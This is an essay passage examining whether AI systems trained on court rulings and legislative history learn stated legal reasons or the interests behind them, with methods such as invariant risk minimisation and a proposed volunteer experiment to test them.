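Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic. Law students had done the same in that experiment, but the judges had not. Posner and Saran reworded the prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but this didn't work.

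Their follow-up of January 2026, *Silicon Formalism*, used a different experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case, which turned on which state's law applied. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no sign that sympathy did. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, gives the scores when Posner and Saran put the same question to language models:

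| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The bottom two models have presumably also read a great deal of law, yet they did no better than chance at choosing between two states. Reading legal text is therefore not enough to make a model a formalist, and the top models' strict rule-following probably comes partly from their later training in careful reasoning.

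Posner's explanation, given in an April 2026 lecture, is that models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* On this view, GPT-4o is like a historian who has read the nineteen speeches about falling parcels and believes them all.

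The experiments support only part of this. Posner and Saran asked the models to decide a case, and a model that knows how judges behave might still apply the law when asked to act as one. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models were somewhat less formalist when asked to predict what a judge would do than when asked to decide themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models that played jurors with assigned personal profiles based their decisions partly on ideology and on affinity with the defendant. So models seem to know something about how extralegal factors influence decisions, but to apply the law strictly by default.

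*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models clustered more tightly than the justices did. Most models agreed about equally often with both wings of the Court, partly because the justices decide many cases unanimously or nearly so.

### Is the official story good enough?

Learning the official reasons could be a good result, since the public at least accepts them. A system that believed the nineteen speeches would apply the safety principle to every new machine, even though the couriers would strongly object.

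But a formalist also carries forward any bargains behind the precedents. Posner and Saran think judges' departures from the law may be a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discussed the study in 2025 and were amused by its argument that GPT-4o probably falls short of the judges because it decides like a student.

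Katz and Zamir's results further weaken the official story. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. A designer therefore couldn't learn from these models how a society weighs its rules against fairness, at least not by asking them for decisions.

The experiments also provide little evidence about bargaining. The legally irrelevant influence in them was sympathy, which some people would call a value, and nobody lobbied the judges or threatened to stop delivering to the pharmacy. The car accident question also had a correct answer, which the first case about a new machine often lacks. *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces a paper's abstract that lists novelty first among the kinds of case that force judges to engage directly with contested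 values.

Models do disagree about rules for new technology. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the AI Act, into formal logic. A program then searched for cases where the translations gave different answers, and a model wrote those cases out for lawyers to read. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for the police. Legal commentators also disagree about this provision, so the models had no single official account to repeat.

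### Training on reasons and dissents

One remedy is to train the system on more of the record, so that it learns to predict the majority's reasons and the dissenters' objections as well as the fact that Carpenter won. The reasons show which facts mattered, and the dissents show where the law was uncertain. For instance, Gorsuch's reasons in *Carpenter* were a better guide to his vote in *Chatrie* than his vote in *Carpenter* was.

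The method fails when the stated reasons are pretexts. Training a system on more opinions like those of the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study would only make it more confident in the wrong cause. A dissent can expose a pretext, but only if the dissenter knows about the deal and is willing to write about it. All nineteen councillors talked about parcels, so their record contains no such dissent.

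Judges also choose what to write down. Norton says that if the law compelled her to set a bad precedent, she would, but she would probably rule aloud from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote saying she disliked the result. She also warns lawyers that they may regret her ruling and suggests that they settle. If they do, there is no ruling. Written opinions therefore probably overrepresent decisions that judges are comfortable explaining.

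Katz and Zamir found that requiring models to give reasons barely changed their decisions. They only prompted models that were already trained. Training models to give reasons might change their decisions more, or it might just improve the reasons they write.

### Patterns that hold everywhere

A second approach automates the historian's comparison between towns, and keeps only the patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant risk minimisation* is the formal version of this idea. Its inventors, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), divide the data into *environments*, such as towns, and split the system into two parts. One part, $\Phi$, picks out features of a case, and the other, $w$, turns those features into a decision. With $R^e$ as the error in environment $e$, the method solves

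$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

The condition on the right allows the system to use a feature only if the best way of using it is the same in every environment.

The best-known demonstration used pictures of handwritten digits, which the system had to sort into low and high. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of them, so the shape of the digit gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time in one training set and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test. A system trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored about 17 per cent in the test. One trained with the new method scored about 67 per cent.

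Colour in this experiment is rather like the couriers' interest. Here is how the two rules might score on 100 rulings in each of three towns, if each town's leading interest conflicts with safety in ten of them:

| Rule | Town A: couriers win 7 conflicts in 10 | Town B: couriers win 1 in 10 | Town C: innkeepers win 7 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the safety principle" | 93 | 99 | 93 |
| "Follow the couriers' interest" | 97 | 91 | 83 |

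(The last figure assumes that couriers and innkeepers object to different machines.) Comparing towns A and C helps separate the two rules, because the principle fits equally well in both towns and the couriers' interest doesn't. Towns A and B alone aren't enough, because both scores move by six points, so the two rules are equally stable. The useful comparison is therefore between towns with different interests, rather than more or less of the same one.

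The number of towns matters too. With only one environment, any rule passes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) proves that in a simple linear setting the method needs more environments than there are misleading features. With fewer, a system can use some of those features, satisfy the condition and make fewer errors in training than one that ignores them all. The paper also shows that in more complicated settings the method can fail badly when new cases differ too much from the training data, which is the situation it was meant for. The inventors' guarantee also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the model, though two were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes cases where two environments are enough in principle to determine the answer, but the version of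 the method that people can compute misses it.

History probably won't provide enough independent cases. There are fifty American states and 27 members of the EU, but they copy each other's laws, and the same companies lobby in many of them. Most of the states that banned yellow margarine had dairy farmers. The method needs exceptions like the cotton states, but there were few kinds of exception.

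Training on more environments would not fully solve the problem. The method was designed to remove features that accompany the answer without causing it, such as colour, but the couriers' pressure helps cause the rulings. If the system knows how strong the couriers are in each town, the rule "ban what is dangerous, unless strong couriers want something else" may hold everywhere, and the method will keep it. The method would also keep an interest that exists everywhere, such as established firms' interest in keeping out newcomers, as if it were a principle. It would discard values that only some societies hold, such as the caution about embryo research that Germans drew from their own history.

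### Putting the couriers in the model

The alternative is to treat the interests as variables and estimate their effect. For a machine with danger $D$ that threatens the couriers' work to degree $T$, in a town where the couriers have strength $s$, one might assume

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ban})}{1-P(\text{ban})}=a+b\,D+c\,s\,T$$

Once the system has estimated $a$, $b$ and $c$ from past rulings, it sets $s$ to zero and works out what the council would have done if the couriers had been powerless. Stigler's study of truck limits used a roughly similar regression, though he wanted to find the railroads' influence rather than subtract it.

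*The Judge Variable* (2025) compares models trained on the past rulings of individual judges with a general model trained on similar cases from many judges. The specialist models predicted better, which suggests that a system can learn a particular judge's habits. But a habit may be a prejudice, a sound view of the law or both, and the rulings are not labeled to show which.

The equation has the same gap. Population density could distort its estimate of $c$, as it may have distorted Stigler's railroad result, and the data can't justify setting $s$ to zero. Someone who thinks the town values the couriers' wages would keep $s$ in the equation, fit the past equally well and ban the pavement robot. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-and-reward problem again, but here the disputed assumption is at least written down, so people can argue about it.

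### Learning from change

The last approach is to study how norms changed. An interest that stayed the same for fifty years can't by itself explain why a rule changed in that time, so changes in rules might be less confounded than the rules themselves. *ProgressGym* (2024) was an early attempt to learn from moral change, motivated by the fear that AI systems will lock in the moral mistakes of the present. It used nine centuries of text and 18 language models representing different periods, and set three tasks: following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback when a system influences the people it learns from. Its baseline methods either keep updating a system or project past trends forward.

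Projecting from past rules is risky when the rules were made by bargaining. A straight line through the margarine taxes of 1886 and 1902 gives a tax of 18 cents a pound on yellow margarine in 1918, and a subsidy of a cent and a half on white. The actual rates did not change until soybeans divided Midwestern farmers. A better method would use more than two points, but it would still have to determine whether a rule changed because people changed their minds or because farmers changed crops.

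Moral change is less confounded only when people's interests stayed the same, and new technology usually changes them. Many of the people who could write in thirteenth-century Europe also worked for the Church, so a shift in the written record over nine centuries is partly a shift in who was writing. Calling the change progress is also a value judgment. A system that extrapolates moral trends has to assume that they mostly run in the right direction, which the trends can't establish.

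### A test

Of these studies, only *By Their Fruits* used rules for new technology, and it compared readings of a text but did not examine why legislators adopted it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* used digits and artificial data, *The Judge Variable* used court rulings by individual judges, and *ProgressGym* dealt with moral values in general.

The methods are hard to test on history because nobody knows the true mixture of causes behind a past rule, and a large model has probably read about the outcome. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which repeats a study of how laypeople judge carelessness, deals with memorised answers by measuring how a model's responses differ between versions of a scenario. That helps with memorisation but doesn't reveal what caused a past rule. It would be better to create some new rules under conditions where the researchers set the causes themselves.

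Suppose researchers recruit 300 volunteers. Each one first says privately which of a long list of new machines a town should ban, with nothing to gain from the answer. The researchers then form 60 committees of five and assign each committee one of six interests, with ten committees per interest. For example, some members of a committee might earn an extra $20 whenever it bans a machine that delivers parcels. Every committee rules on 20 machines and publishes its reasons and any dissents. A second group of volunteers reads these and votes on whether to accept each ruling, which gives the committees a reason to sound impartial. The researchers choose the machines so that private judgment and interest favor the same ruling on 18 of the 20. Halfway through, they change who gets paid for what, to add some history, and make it expensive to reverse an earlier ruling, to add some path dependence.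 At three hours each and $20 an hour, the first 300 people would cost $18,000 before bonuses.

Researchers would then use the 1,200 rulings to train five versions of the same small model, one on the rulings alone and one by each of the four methods. *By Their Fruits* suggests searching for test machines on which the rival explanations disagree. The score would be how often each version's ruling matches the volunteers' private judgment when the interest favors the opposite ruling. Researchers could also hide three of the six interests from the version that models them, since historians may not know every interest behind a ruling, and reduce the number of groups to see how soon the invariance method fails.

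This test makes the normative assumption that people's values are what they express when they have nothing at stake. That is disputable, since people who have something to lose sometimes think harder. The stakes are also tiny, and none of the committees includes bishops. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success. If a method can't find the volunteers' values when their interests are known and the record is complete, it is unlikely to find the dairy lobby's. A method that passed would deserve a trial on the truck limits of the early 1930s, which can be compared across 48 states.
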